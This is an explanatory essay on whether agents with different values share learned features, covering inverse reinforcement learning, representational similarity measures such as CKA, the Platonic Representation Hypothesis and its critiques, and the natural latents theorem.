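# Whether agents with different values learn the same features, and what follows for learning human values from behaviour

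## The question: same features, different weights

Two agents can want different things and still describe the world in the same terms. A vegetarian and a butcher, for example, will agree about which shops sell meat. How far this holds for people, animals and AI systems is an open question in machine learning, neuroscience and AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. The question matters most when inferring someone's values from their behaviour, because the observer may describe that behaviour in different terms from those the person uses when deciding what to do.

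A small invented world makes the question easier to handle. It has four rooms, which differ only in whether they hold food and whether they give shelter. Agent A cares mostly about food and agent B mostly about shelter. Suppose A gives food a weight of 0.8 and shelter 0.2, and B does the reverse. Then each room is worth this much to each of them:

| Room | Food | Shelter | Worth to A | Worth to B |
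|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When every door is open, A and B both walk into room 1, so nobody could tell them apart. If room 1 is locked, A goes to room 2 and B goes to room 3.

The table is based on the assumption that both agents represent both properties, but they might not. If A's weight on shelter fell to zero, A could sort the rooms into "food" and "no food" and lose nothing. This matters to the watcher, whose own table has a column for food and a column for shelter. If B's table has the same two columns, the watcher needs to find only two weights to predict what B will do in a room that neither has seen before. But perhaps B sorts rooms by how dark they are, and the sheltered rooms happen to be the dark ones. Two weights will then fit everything B does in these four rooms, but the prediction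 will fail the first time B meets a sheltered room lit by a skylight.

### Features, rewards and weights

A *feature*, usually written φ, is a property of a situation that a system computes from its input and can use, such as "there is food here". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the inner workings of image-recognition networks, defines it more simply as "a scalar function of the input", meaning anything that turns an input into a single number. The essay reports that InceptionV1, one such network, has units in its early layers that respond to curved lines at a particular angle, and a unit in a later layer that responds to a dog's head whichever way the dog is facing. The dog-head unit computes a *high-level feature*, one that summarises many low-level details such as the brightness of a pixel. "A person is in pain" is also a high-level feature, and most of what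 people care about seems to be of this kind.

A *representation* is the pattern of internal activity by which a system encodes a situation. Features can be read out of a representation, but a single neuron doesn't always correspond to a single feature. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A *world model* is what an agent encodes about how situations follow from one another and from its actions, such as that this door leads to room 3 or that food eaten today is gone tomorrow. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the term more narrowly. It requires only that a simple function can recover a simplified state of the world from the network's internal state, and it leaves the effects of actions to future work. Evidence for a world model in this sense shows that an agent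 encodes the state of its world, but not that it can predict what its actions will do.

*Reward* is a number for how good a situation is for an agent. The *value weighting*, w, is the list of numbers for how much, and in which direction, each feature counts. For a situation s with k features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

For A in room 2 this comes to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, as in the table.

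The formula has a long history in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward an agent pursues from its observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms for inferring rewards, one of them for rewards approximated by a linear function. They called the main problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same behaviour optimal. The four rooms have this problem too, because an agent with any two positive weights goes into room 1 when all the doors are open.

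Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can do about as well as an expert, by the expert's own standard, without recovering the expert's weights. They assumed that the learner knows the features φ and that only the weights w are unknown. Because the reward is linear in the features, the long-run value of any behaviour is w·μ, where μ lists the total of each feature that the behaviour is expected to collect, with later amounts discounted. Two behaviours with the same μ are therefore equally good under every w, so the algorithm looks for behaviour whose totals match the expert's. The guarantee depends entirely on φ, which the programmer had to supply, and Abbeel and Ng listed the automatic construction of features as an open problem.

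### Three ways to have different values

Their second experiment represents different values as different weights on the same features. They built a highway simulator in which the car drives at 25 metres per second, faster than all the traffic around it. Five of the fifteen features described the car's position across the road, including off the road on either side, and ten described the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, where zero means a collision. One of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm looked for weights that would reproduce each style.

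The "nice" driver avoided other cars, and the algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.0767. The "nasty" driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the weight was +0.2340. Although the weights have opposite signs, both drivers need to know what a collision is and when one is coming. A and B also put different weights on the same features, but they differ only in emphasis.

**Zero weight on something another agent cares about.** A third style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore the other cars. Here the weight on collisions was 0.0094, next to nothing beside the 0.8126 on being in the middle lane. In the demonstration this driver hit other cars as often as the driver of another style, who kept coming back onto the road on purpose to hit them; both scored 0.06 on the collision feature. The deliberate one got a weight of 0.1079. How often a thing happens to an agent is evidently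 a poor guide to whether the agent cares about it. (Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory guarantees nothing about individual weights, though they thought these made intuitive sense.)

An agent may have a reason to represent a feature even if it gives that feature zero weight. If rain spoils food, an A who doesn't care about shelter will still want to know which rooms have a roof.

An agent may value a feature that another agent lacks. Suppose a third agent, C, wants quiet, and the only quiet room is room 4, which has no food or shelter. A watcher who describes rooms by food and shelter sees C choose room 4 every time and concludes that C dislikes both. Negative weights on food and shelter fit everything C has done, but they also imply that C would leave if somebody brought food into the room, even if it stayed quiet.

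Abbeel and Ng allow for a reward that the features do not quite cover. They write it as w·φ(s) + ε(s), where ε is the remainder, and prove that the learner falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest value of ε. This bound is reassuring when ε is small. In room 4 both of the watcher's features are zero, so ε must equal C's entire reward there, whatever the weights.

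On paper, it is easy to confuse a zero weight with a missing feature. If a joint list of features includes quiet, we can write a 0 next to B's name, and the sums come out the same whether B notices quiet but doesn't care about it or has never been able to tell a quiet room from a noisy one. The difference appears when circumstances change. If B is offered a better shelter in return for finding quiet rooms, B can start at once if B already notices quiet, but otherwise must first learn what to look for.

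### Three senses of "sharing a feature"

When people say that two systems share a feature, they may mean that both contain the information, that both make it easy to read out, or that both use it to make choices. Evidence that both contain the information is not evidence that it is easy to read out of either, and an easy readout is not evidence that either system uses it.

Containing information is easy. A photograph of room 2 contains the information that the room has food in it, and so does a hard disk that stores the photograph. Li and colleagues give a more surprising case, a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens about systems that change over time by a fixed rule. If the state of such a system takes n numbers to describe, and an instrument reports just one number at each step, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 consecutive readings are enough to reconstruct the whole state. So a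 machine that only stored the readings would contain full information about the system.

A stricter test is whether a feature has an easy *readout*, a simple and usually linear function that extracts one quantity from a representation. Researchers fit the function on some examples and test it on others. Success alone does not show that the system has learned the feature, so Li and colleagues also check whether an equally simple function works on the raw input. If it does, the system need not have learned anything. They show that this happens more easily than one would expect. Plain counts of which words occur near which others already give a rough linear model of gender and of which capital belongs to which country. They therefore hold that the linear maps of places and dates that others have found inside language models are not yet proof of a learned world model.

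It is harder still to show that a network uses a feature. Li and colleagues describe a network whose internal state has two parts. One part holds a perfectly readable world model, but the output depends only on the other. A readout would find the world model even though the network doesn't use it. Researchers can test for use by changing a feature and seeing whether the output changes. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they set the neuron's value to zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they set it to one, it wrote positive text, so the network was using the feature.

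An agent can use a feature without valuing it. If A looks for a roof only because rain spoils food, A uses shelter in every choice but gives it no weight. For someone inferring values from behaviour, though, two agents share a feature in the relevant sense only if both use it, because a feature that never affects an agent's choices doesn't show in its behaviour. Someone who wants to find a human concept inside an AI system and point the system at it could start with an easy readout of that concept.

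### Where the question comes from

The question comes partly from work on value learning. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah (2018) distinguishes two aims for inverse reinforcement learning. One is to imitate humans, which at best matches their performance. The other, more ambitious aim is to learn an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI system can maximise it and do better for people than they could do for themselves. Shah adds that this is difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for. The ambitious aim requires much better features than imitation does. An imitator stays close to situations that people have already produced, where darkness and shelter go together, but a system that maximises will eventually reach situations where they don't, such as the room with the skylight.

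The second origin is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It holds that the world can be summarised compactly in certain ways that keep the information needed for prediction, and that a wide variety of minds will arrive at the same summaries. To predict whether people will leave a room hungry, it helps to know that there is bread on the table, but the position of each crumb hardly matters. If the hypothesis is right, the watcher gets φ with almost no extra work, because A, B and the watcher will all have "food" and "shelter" on their lists. The research programme is small. *Natural abstractions*, a directory entry on it, estimates that it has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. The results listed there include a paper by Wentworth and David Lorell on natural latents, which are hidden variables meant to stay stable from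 one agent's way of describing the world to another's.

Opponents of the hypothesis object to it for different reasons. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* attributes agreement between minds almost entirely to similarities in the minds themselves. On that view, two people will share most of their features even if their values differ, but a person may share few with a very different machine. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) argues that there is typically no one true way for a living creature to divide the world into states, because the division depends on the goals it is pursuing at that moment. If so, even one person's features may change during a day.

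The third origin is interpretability research, the study of what happens inside trained networks. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a claim they called universality. A circuit is a group of features and the connections between them. The researchers had found curve detectors, and detectors for the border between a sharp region and a blurred one, in four different designs of image network. Some low-level features also recurred in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual collection of labelled objects. They described this evidence as anecdotal. They also pointed out that the activity of two different features, such as a detector for fur and a detector for a dog's body, could rise and fall together across thousands of pictures.

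More systematic comparisons have followed, with mixed results. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026) found that, for pairs of large vision models, a few hundred shared features were typically enough to recover 89 to 98 per cent of the accuracy of the full circuits. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) looked at how language models compare numbers. Models in the Qwen family did it in much the same way at every size tested, with a few components writing the relevant signal. In other families the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components, so similar behaviour did not mean a similar mechanism. Both studies compared networks doing the same task, and neither tested networks that used the same information for opposite goals, as the nice driver and the nasty one did.

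## How sharing is measured, and how far large models agree

Most comparisons of large models measure *representational similarity*, a single score for how alike two systems' encodings of the same inputs are, rather than looking for particular features. Individual units are hard to compare directly, because one network may have 768 units in a layer and another 4,096, and there is no reason for unit 12 to do the same job in both. Researchers therefore usually compare relations between items. For example, they show both systems the same thousand pictures and check whether the pictures that one system encodes alike are also encoded alike by the other.

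### Centred kernel alignment

The most common score of this kind is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks. The recipe for the linear version is short. Record each system's activity in a table with one row per item and one column per unit, call the tables X and Y, and subtract each column's average. Within each system, multiply every pair of rows together to get a number for how alike the system encodes those two items. Then multiply the matching numbers from the two systems, add them all up, and divide by the overall size of the two sets, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. The whole procedure comes to

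CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

CKA stays the same when a system's activity is rotated or all multiplied by a constant, but changes when one direction is stretched more than the others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it to be sensitive to such stretching because they proved that a score which ignores it gives the same result for every pair of systems once there are at least as many units as items. In a simple test, they took ten networks of identical design, trained from different random starting points, and matched each layer to the most similar layer in another network. CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, while the best alternative based on correlation or regression did so 45.4 per cent of the time.

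The drawback is that a direction counts only as much as the activity varies along it. The four rooms illustrate the problem. Let a be +1 if a room has food and −1 if it doesn't, and let b be the same for shelter. Across the four rooms, a and b are independent and each has a variance of 1. System X encodes a room as the pair (10a, b), so most of the variation in its activity comes from food. System Y encodes only 10a.

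| Room | Encoding in X | Encoding in Y | Similarity to room 1 in X | Similarity to room 1 in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | 10 | 101 | 100 |
| 2 | (10, −1) | 10 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 | (−10, 1) | −10 | −99 | −100 |
| 4 | (−10, −1) | −10 | −101 | −100 |

The last two columns are nearly identical, and the same is true of the similarities to the other rooms. After division by the number of rooms, XᵀX has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, YᵀY is 100, and YᵀX is (100, 0). So

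CKA = 100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995

Yet Y contains nothing about shelter. With room 1 locked, anyone choosing for agent B from Y alone could not tell room 3 from room 4. Someone who values b could not tell from a score of 0.99995 that it is missing. The score depends on the factor of ten, which has nothing to do with how much b matters to anyone. If X had encoded the rooms as (a, b) and Y as a, the same loss would have lowered CKA to 0.71. A system that kept shelter and lost food would score 0.01 against the original X.

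### Why an average does not vouch for one readout

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) clarifies what a high CKA is evidence of. It proves that linear CKA is exactly the normalised average, over many targets, of the agreement between linear readouts from X and Y. A target assigns a number to every item, such as +1 for each sheltered room and −1 for the rest. For each target, the best linear readout is fitted from X and another from Y, with a penalty on large weights. Their agreement is the sum, over all items, of the product of their outputs, which is large when both readouts give a strong signal and the signals match. The targets have to be uncorrelated from one item to the next and equally variable, which in practice means arbitrary labellings of the items. Several other popular scores are the same kind of average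 with a different penalty.

A high CKA therefore means that the readouts people can get from two systems agree on average. But a person's values are one particular target, or a handful of them. In the four rooms, the readout of food is 100a from both X and Y, a strong signal and a perfect match. The readout of shelter is b from X and zero from Y. Shelter adds nothing to the average agreement, and its loss barely affects the normalisation, because even in X the shelter signal is a hundred times weaker than the food signal.

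Looking at the worst target instead of the average one does not fix this. Harvey and colleagues define such a score, and it is zero for X and Y, but it is also zero for two perfect copies of X. With four rooms and two features, no linear readout can recover certain labellings from either copy, such as +1 for rooms 1 and 4 and −1 for the other two. A more useful test is to fix the target in advance, which Harvey and colleagues suggest for comparisons guided by a hypothesis. This requires labelling the items for the feature in question. That is easy for shelter, but someone trying to learn another person's values may not know which features to label.

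Gaps like this factor of ten also appear in trained networks. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to report two properties of a string of zeros and ones. A weighted sum was enough to compute the easy property, while the hard one was highly non-linear. The network got both right on every test item, but in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent.

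They then compared networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that also compares the relations between items. The network that computed both properties was very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard property were not very similar even to each other. Two causes explain most of the gap between the easy and hard properties. First, networks tend to learn easy properties first, and what they learn first takes up more of the representation. The gap narrowed when networks were trained on the hard property first. Second, a hard property can have several solutions that no linear map turns into one another, so two networks can compute the same property but encode it differently.

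Many features people care about, such as whether a person is in pain, are unlikely to be computable as a weighted sum of pixels. If large models behave like these small ones, these scores will barely count them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which first described the experiments, reports that the imbalance also affects which features a network uses when it later learns another task, so a feature with low variance is harder to notice and may also be less likely to be used.

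### Nearest neighbours and stitching

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* ignores the size of similarities and compares only which items are nearest. For each item, it lists the k items that system X encodes most similarly, then does the same for system Y. The item's score is the fraction of the k items that appear in both lists, and the overall score is the average over all items. Unrelated systems score about k/(n − 1) by chance, where n is the number of items. The method also works when one system handles pictures and the other text, as long as each picture has a caption.

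This score depends only on which items are among the nearest k, not on their distance or order. It would not have detected the missing shelter either. With k = 1, rooms 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours in both systems, and so are rooms 3 and 4, so X and Y get a perfect 1. How much the score can detect depends on how crowded the collection is. If there were thousands of rooms with every degree of food and shelter, the nearest neighbours in X would have to match in both respects, but those in Y only in food, and the overlap would drop.

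*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's encoding. Researchers join the front half of one trained network to the back half of another with a simple trainable layer, then measure how well the hybrid does the second network's task. Lenc and Vedaldi used this method in 2015 to show that a network trained on photographs of objects and one trained on photographs of places were largely compatible, and that early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.

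Stitching tests only for the features that the back half needs. A back half that sorts rooms by food will work with Y, whereas one that sorts them by shelter will fail. Success with the food task therefore doesn't show whether Y encodes shelter. This makes stitching a better test than CKA of whether lost information matters, but only for the task that the receiving network already performs. It is also one-sided, since a front half with many extra features will usually pass. Because the joining layer adjusts the front half's output, success shows that the two encodings are compatible after an adjustment but doesn't establish that they are the same.

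### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Much of the recent argument about shared features started with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities (such as text or images) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. According to the hypothesis, images and text are like those shadows, and larger models come closer to representing the reality behind them.

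They supported the idea with two comparisons of their own. In the first, they measured how many of 19 image tasks each of 78 vision models could do well, and compared the models' encodings of 1,000 photographs. The models that did well on more tasks had more similar encodings. In the second, they gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it encoded close together belonged to pictures that a vision model also encoded close together.

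The trend was clear, but with k = 10 the scores rose to only 0.16 out of a possible 1, against about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement. They had tried CKA first and found "a very weak trend", even between models of the same modality. They preferred nearest neighbours because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. They limited the claim of convergence to systems that do many tasks well, and accepted that special-purpose systems might not converge.

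Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of the trend comes from model size, through both width and depth. CKA between two systems that produce pure noise should be close to zero, but it rises with the number of units per item, so wide layers inflate it. For Gaussian noise with as many units as items, it is about one half. Depth raises scores because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Stronger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if their representations were not converging.

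Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that each picture gets the wrong one, compute the score again, and repeat this many times. The shuffled scores show what the same two models would get with no real correspondence between the items. Gröger and colleagues take the value that only 5 per cent of them exceed, call it τ, and rescale:

calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the observed score is below τ

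When the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, the score for each shuffle is also the best over all pairs, so the correction accounts for choosing the best pair.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the 1,024 captioned pictures from the original study. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which inputs are near each other and not on the overall layout, and they named this weaker claim after Aristotle. They caution that similarity has no natural scale, so calibration can provide evidence of convergence but cannot prove it.

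### How fine the agreement is

In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. The nearest thing to a photograph of a car may be a photograph of a lorry, and a picture model and a text model can agree on that only because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With k = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

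In the larger collection both models find better neighbours, but different ones. The vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of models that share a modality kept much more of their agreement on the enlarged collections, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62, so a larger collection doesn't by itself eliminate agreement.

Koepke and colleagues found that agreement on broad categories remained. When they let k grow with the collection to cover the nearest 1 per cent, the overlap between pictures and text stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent. The "local" agreement that survived Gröger's calibration is therefore agreement about fairly broad groups of things, which looks less fine-grained than "local" suggests.

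One objection is that captions leave things out. Koepke and colleagues had a model write descriptions of up to 500 words for a large set of labelled photographs. Longer descriptions increased agreement at first, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, the agreement between vision and language models then reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between different vision models. Measured by RSA, which in their version compares the full ranking of similarities, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent. This gap fits the example of the rooms, since CKA mostly reflects the few directions with the most variance. Keeping only the top three directions in each model gave an RSA agreement of 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. Models within one modality agreed on these remaining directions, so they were not noise.

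Koepke and colleagues describe the two kinds of model as having different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis takes its name from the same idea. Koepke and colleagues also found that the original trend, in which stronger language models align better with vision models, no longer holds for recent models when strength is measured by tests of reasoning and general knowledge. It partly continues on two easier measures of language ability.

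Whether a score uses distances may matter more than whether it is local or global. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that nearest-neighbour overlap differs from CKA both in using only nearby items and in recording which items are related but not how far apart they are. To separate these two differences, they built a global score that also doesn't use distance. For each model, they found the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items, and then counted the links that two models shared. After calibration, this overlap rose with the models' ability much as the neighbour score did, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

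They then asked the models to agree on distances too. Each shared link counted according to the formula

weight = exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

where d_X and d_Y are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ, here a different quantity from Gröger's threshold, sets the strictness. At τ = 1, a link twice as long in one model as in the other counts for half, and 86 per cent of the neighbour agreement and 83 per cent of the tree agreement survived. At τ = 0.1, a mismatch of 10 per cent already cuts the weight to 0.39, and the figures were 39 and 35 per cent. At τ = 0.01 about 6 per cent of each was left. A drop was bound to happen as the rule got stricter, and You and colleagues put more weight on another finding, that the advantage of the stronger models also flattened out.

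They conclude that models converge on which things are related, at both scales, but much less on distances. The claim about distances seems better supported. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so the "global" score is partly a local one, and a high correlation between the two scores is less striking than it looks. You and colleagues also used the same 1,024 captioned pictures, so the objection about sparse collections applies to their result as well.

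### Models that agree in representation and differ in reasoning

All of these studies compare encodings, but a system can encode something without using it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied what happens between the encoding and the answer. They gave 16 language models from eight families 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. For each model, they found the first layer at which a simple readout could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models fell from 0.875 before that layer to 0.274 after it, which suggests that the models encoded the problems in similar ways but produced their answers in different ways.

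Surprisingly, the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). Nearest-neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. Mathematics was the exception, with more similarity on the easy problems. Usama and Chang suggest this is because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic but many ways to reason about science or everyday life. They also compared untrained networks, which scored 0.864 with one another, while the trained models scored only 0.612. A high CKA can evidently come from a shared design before either system has learned anything.

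Usama and Chang also tested directly whether models use the information they share. A readout trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct could do the same for another model 66 per cent of the time, so the models seemed to share some of this information. Removing it from a model's activity changed only 1.5 per cent of the answers, or 5.5 per cent on a larger set of problems. They conclude that the models share the information but hardly use it. This is their weakest result, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time, so there was little shared information to remove. The 1.5 per cent figure also rests on the five problems that every model solved.

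*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical paper, makes a more general objection to similarity scores. It argues that scores built from covariance cannot solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state of a system occurs both in sheltered rooms and in dark ones, covariance cannot settle whether the state represents shelter, darkness, or either of the two. When the sheltered rooms are exactly the dark ones, a system that tracks shelter and one that tracks darkness will get a perfect similarity score. The paper recommends examining how a system uses a representation in its tasks, which is close to what stitching and the removal experiments attempt.

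### What this can say about values

The comparisons give some support to the idea that very different systems sort the world into similar broad groups. If one system has a category for food, another probably will too, even if one learned from pictures and the other from text. For finer distinctions, the figures for models trained on the same modality are probably a better guide to how far two people would agree, because people have much the same senses. Those figures are a good deal higher than the ones for models trained on different modalities.

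But these studies provide very little evidence about agents A and B, because the models they compare differ in architecture, training data and modality, but hardly at all in the goals they are trained to pursue. The language models all learned to predict text, and the ones Usama and Chang used were then trained to follow instructions. The vision models had more varied objectives, such as naming objects, filling in missing parts of a picture or matching pictures to captions, but all of these are meant to teach a general ability to interpret images. No pair of models differs in values as the nice driver and the nasty driver do, or as A differs from a version of A that has no use for shelter.

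Two older results suggest that the task does matter. When Kornblith and colleagues compared two networks trained to sort pictures into ten classes, the part of the last hidden layer that the networks shared had about ten dimensions, which is roughly what the task required. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a family of vision models trained to match pictures with captions, agreed less with language models after further training to name objects. This is the closest these studies come to changing one system's goal, but the further training also changed the pictures the models learned from, so we can't tell how much of the drop in agreement came from the new goal.

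## The argument that the world fixes the features

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect shared features even between agents whose goals differ. Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant "far away". A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading. The mouse can ignore the movement of each hair, because noise swamps its effects before they reach anything the mouse could predict. A vet trying to catch the same cat has a different goal but can ignore the hairs for the same reason.

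The mouse comes from Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), whose *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* splits the hypothesis into separate claims. Applied to agents with different values, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The world abstracts well. Small summaries carry most of what one part of the world can tell anyone about distant parts, because noise and chaos wash out the other details.
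2. Every agent is much smaller than the world and has to predict some of it to get what it wants, so it has to work with summaries.
3. The summaries that work well form a small set with clear gaps between its members, not a continuous range.
4. Agents that need to predict end up using summaries from this set, and a general-purpose agent can learn any of them.
5. Therefore two agents in the same environment have the same features available, and their values decide only how much each feature counts.

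A rotating gear illustrates premises 1 and 3. Anyone can estimate its rotation speed from any small patch, using the average speed of the atoms there and their distance from the axis. The speed of a single atom gives no information about a patch on the far side. Anyone can also estimate temperature from any patch, as well as any mixture of the two, such as rotation speed plus 0.3 times temperature. According to premise 3, agents use rotation speed and temperature but not the mixtures.

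### The theorem

The main mathematical support for the argument comes from *Natural Latents*, in which Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can be sure that it can express its own concepts in terms of another's, without knowing what the other's concepts are.

The agents, A and B, could be the pair in the four rooms. Each has a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, which are typically parts of the world separated in space or time. Each model also contains a latent variable, a quantity the agent uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. A's latent is Λᴬ and B's is Λᴮ, and the two may have nothing obvious in common.

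The theorem assumes *agreement on observables*, which means that both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. The agents may disagree about everything else. It also assumes *mediation*, which means that each agent's latent accounts for all the dependence between the observables:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The last condition, *redundancy*, applies only to A. It requires that either observable alone is enough to work out A's latent, so that for some functions f₁ and f₂

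Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. For example, let X₁ be a look into one of the four rooms in the morning and X₂ a look into the same room in the evening. The food and roofs stay the same all day, while everything else, such as the light and the position of the crumbs, changes at random. Either look is enough to tell whether the room has food and shelter. Someone who already knows that can't use the position of the crumbs in the morning to predict their position in the evening. The pair "food and shelter" is therefore a natural latent over the two looks.

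Wentworth and Lorell show that A can be certain that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent B uses, if and only if Λᴬ is a natural latent.

The "if" part has a short proof in the exact case. Because B makes the same predictions as A, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal in B's model too. Given any value of Λᴮ, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent. Since these are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies, each value of Λᴮ allows just one value of Λᴬ. Wentworth and Lorell describe this in terms of information flow, where everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, including Λᴬ, has to pass through B's latent.

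For the "only if" part, suppose B simply remembers X₁. This counts as a mediator, because once X₁ is fixed it can't vary along with X₂. If A's latent is a function of every mediator B could use, then X₁ alone must determine it. B could equally have remembered X₂, so X₂ alone must determine it too, which makes A's latent redundant. A reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that mediation has to be an assumption about A's latent. Otherwise A could pass the test with a constant latent, since a constant is a function of anything.

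### Approximation, a gas and a coin

Real cases rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem has an approximate version. It measures uncertainty by entropy, H, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med is the dependence between the observables that Λ leaves unexplained, and ε_red is the most uncertainty about Λ′ that can remain after seeing only one observable.

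Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. They consider two small chunks of the gas that are not too close together, each containing a great many molecules. Both chunks give nearly the same estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Collisions scramble the molecules so thoroughly that someone who knows the temperature can learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the details of the other. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent. If one person wants the gas hot and another wants it cold, but both can explain how the chunks are related, then both have something in their models from which the temperature can be worked out.

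Their coin example comes with numbers. Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is simply whichever side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is all that connects the two batches, so it mediates exactly and ε_med is 0. The median is nearly redundant: the first batch settles its own median, and the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it. Most of this comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, where the two batches can easily disagree. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about Carol's median. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has a full bit. (Counting the two redundancy errors separately, as 0 and 0.058, halves the bound.)

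The coin also shows that translation can work in only one direction. The coin's bias almost entirely determines Carol's median, but we can't recover the bias from the median, because coins that land heads 60 per cent and 90 per cent of the time both give a median of heads.

### Where different values can get in

These conditions involve only probabilities, not rewards, so the weights w could take any size or sign without affecting the proof. If the nice driver and the nasty driver predict the traffic equally well, and both can account for how the cars' current positions relate to their positions a second later, any natural latent between those two moments follows from either driver's model. But values can still affect whether two agents meet the conditions.

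The theorem requires both agents to predict the same observables. Agent C, who wants quiet, may track how noisy each room is in the morning and in the evening, and "quiet" could be a natural latent over the two. If A has never paid attention to noise, A's model assigns no probabilities to it and the theorem doesn't apply. Premise 2 requires only that an agent predict some of the world, and which part depends on what the agent wants. An agent might keep only the distinctions that affect its own reward, which is a form of state abstraction, and then its model need not explain why a noisy room stays noisy.

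Agents that watch the same things will still collect different evidence. A spends more time in the rooms with food, so A's expectations about the other rooms will be less accurate than B's. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but one of the two authors acknowledged in the discussion of the forum version that it does not always tolerate small errors in agreement on observables. In the same reply, the author mentioned another version, based on Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, that does.

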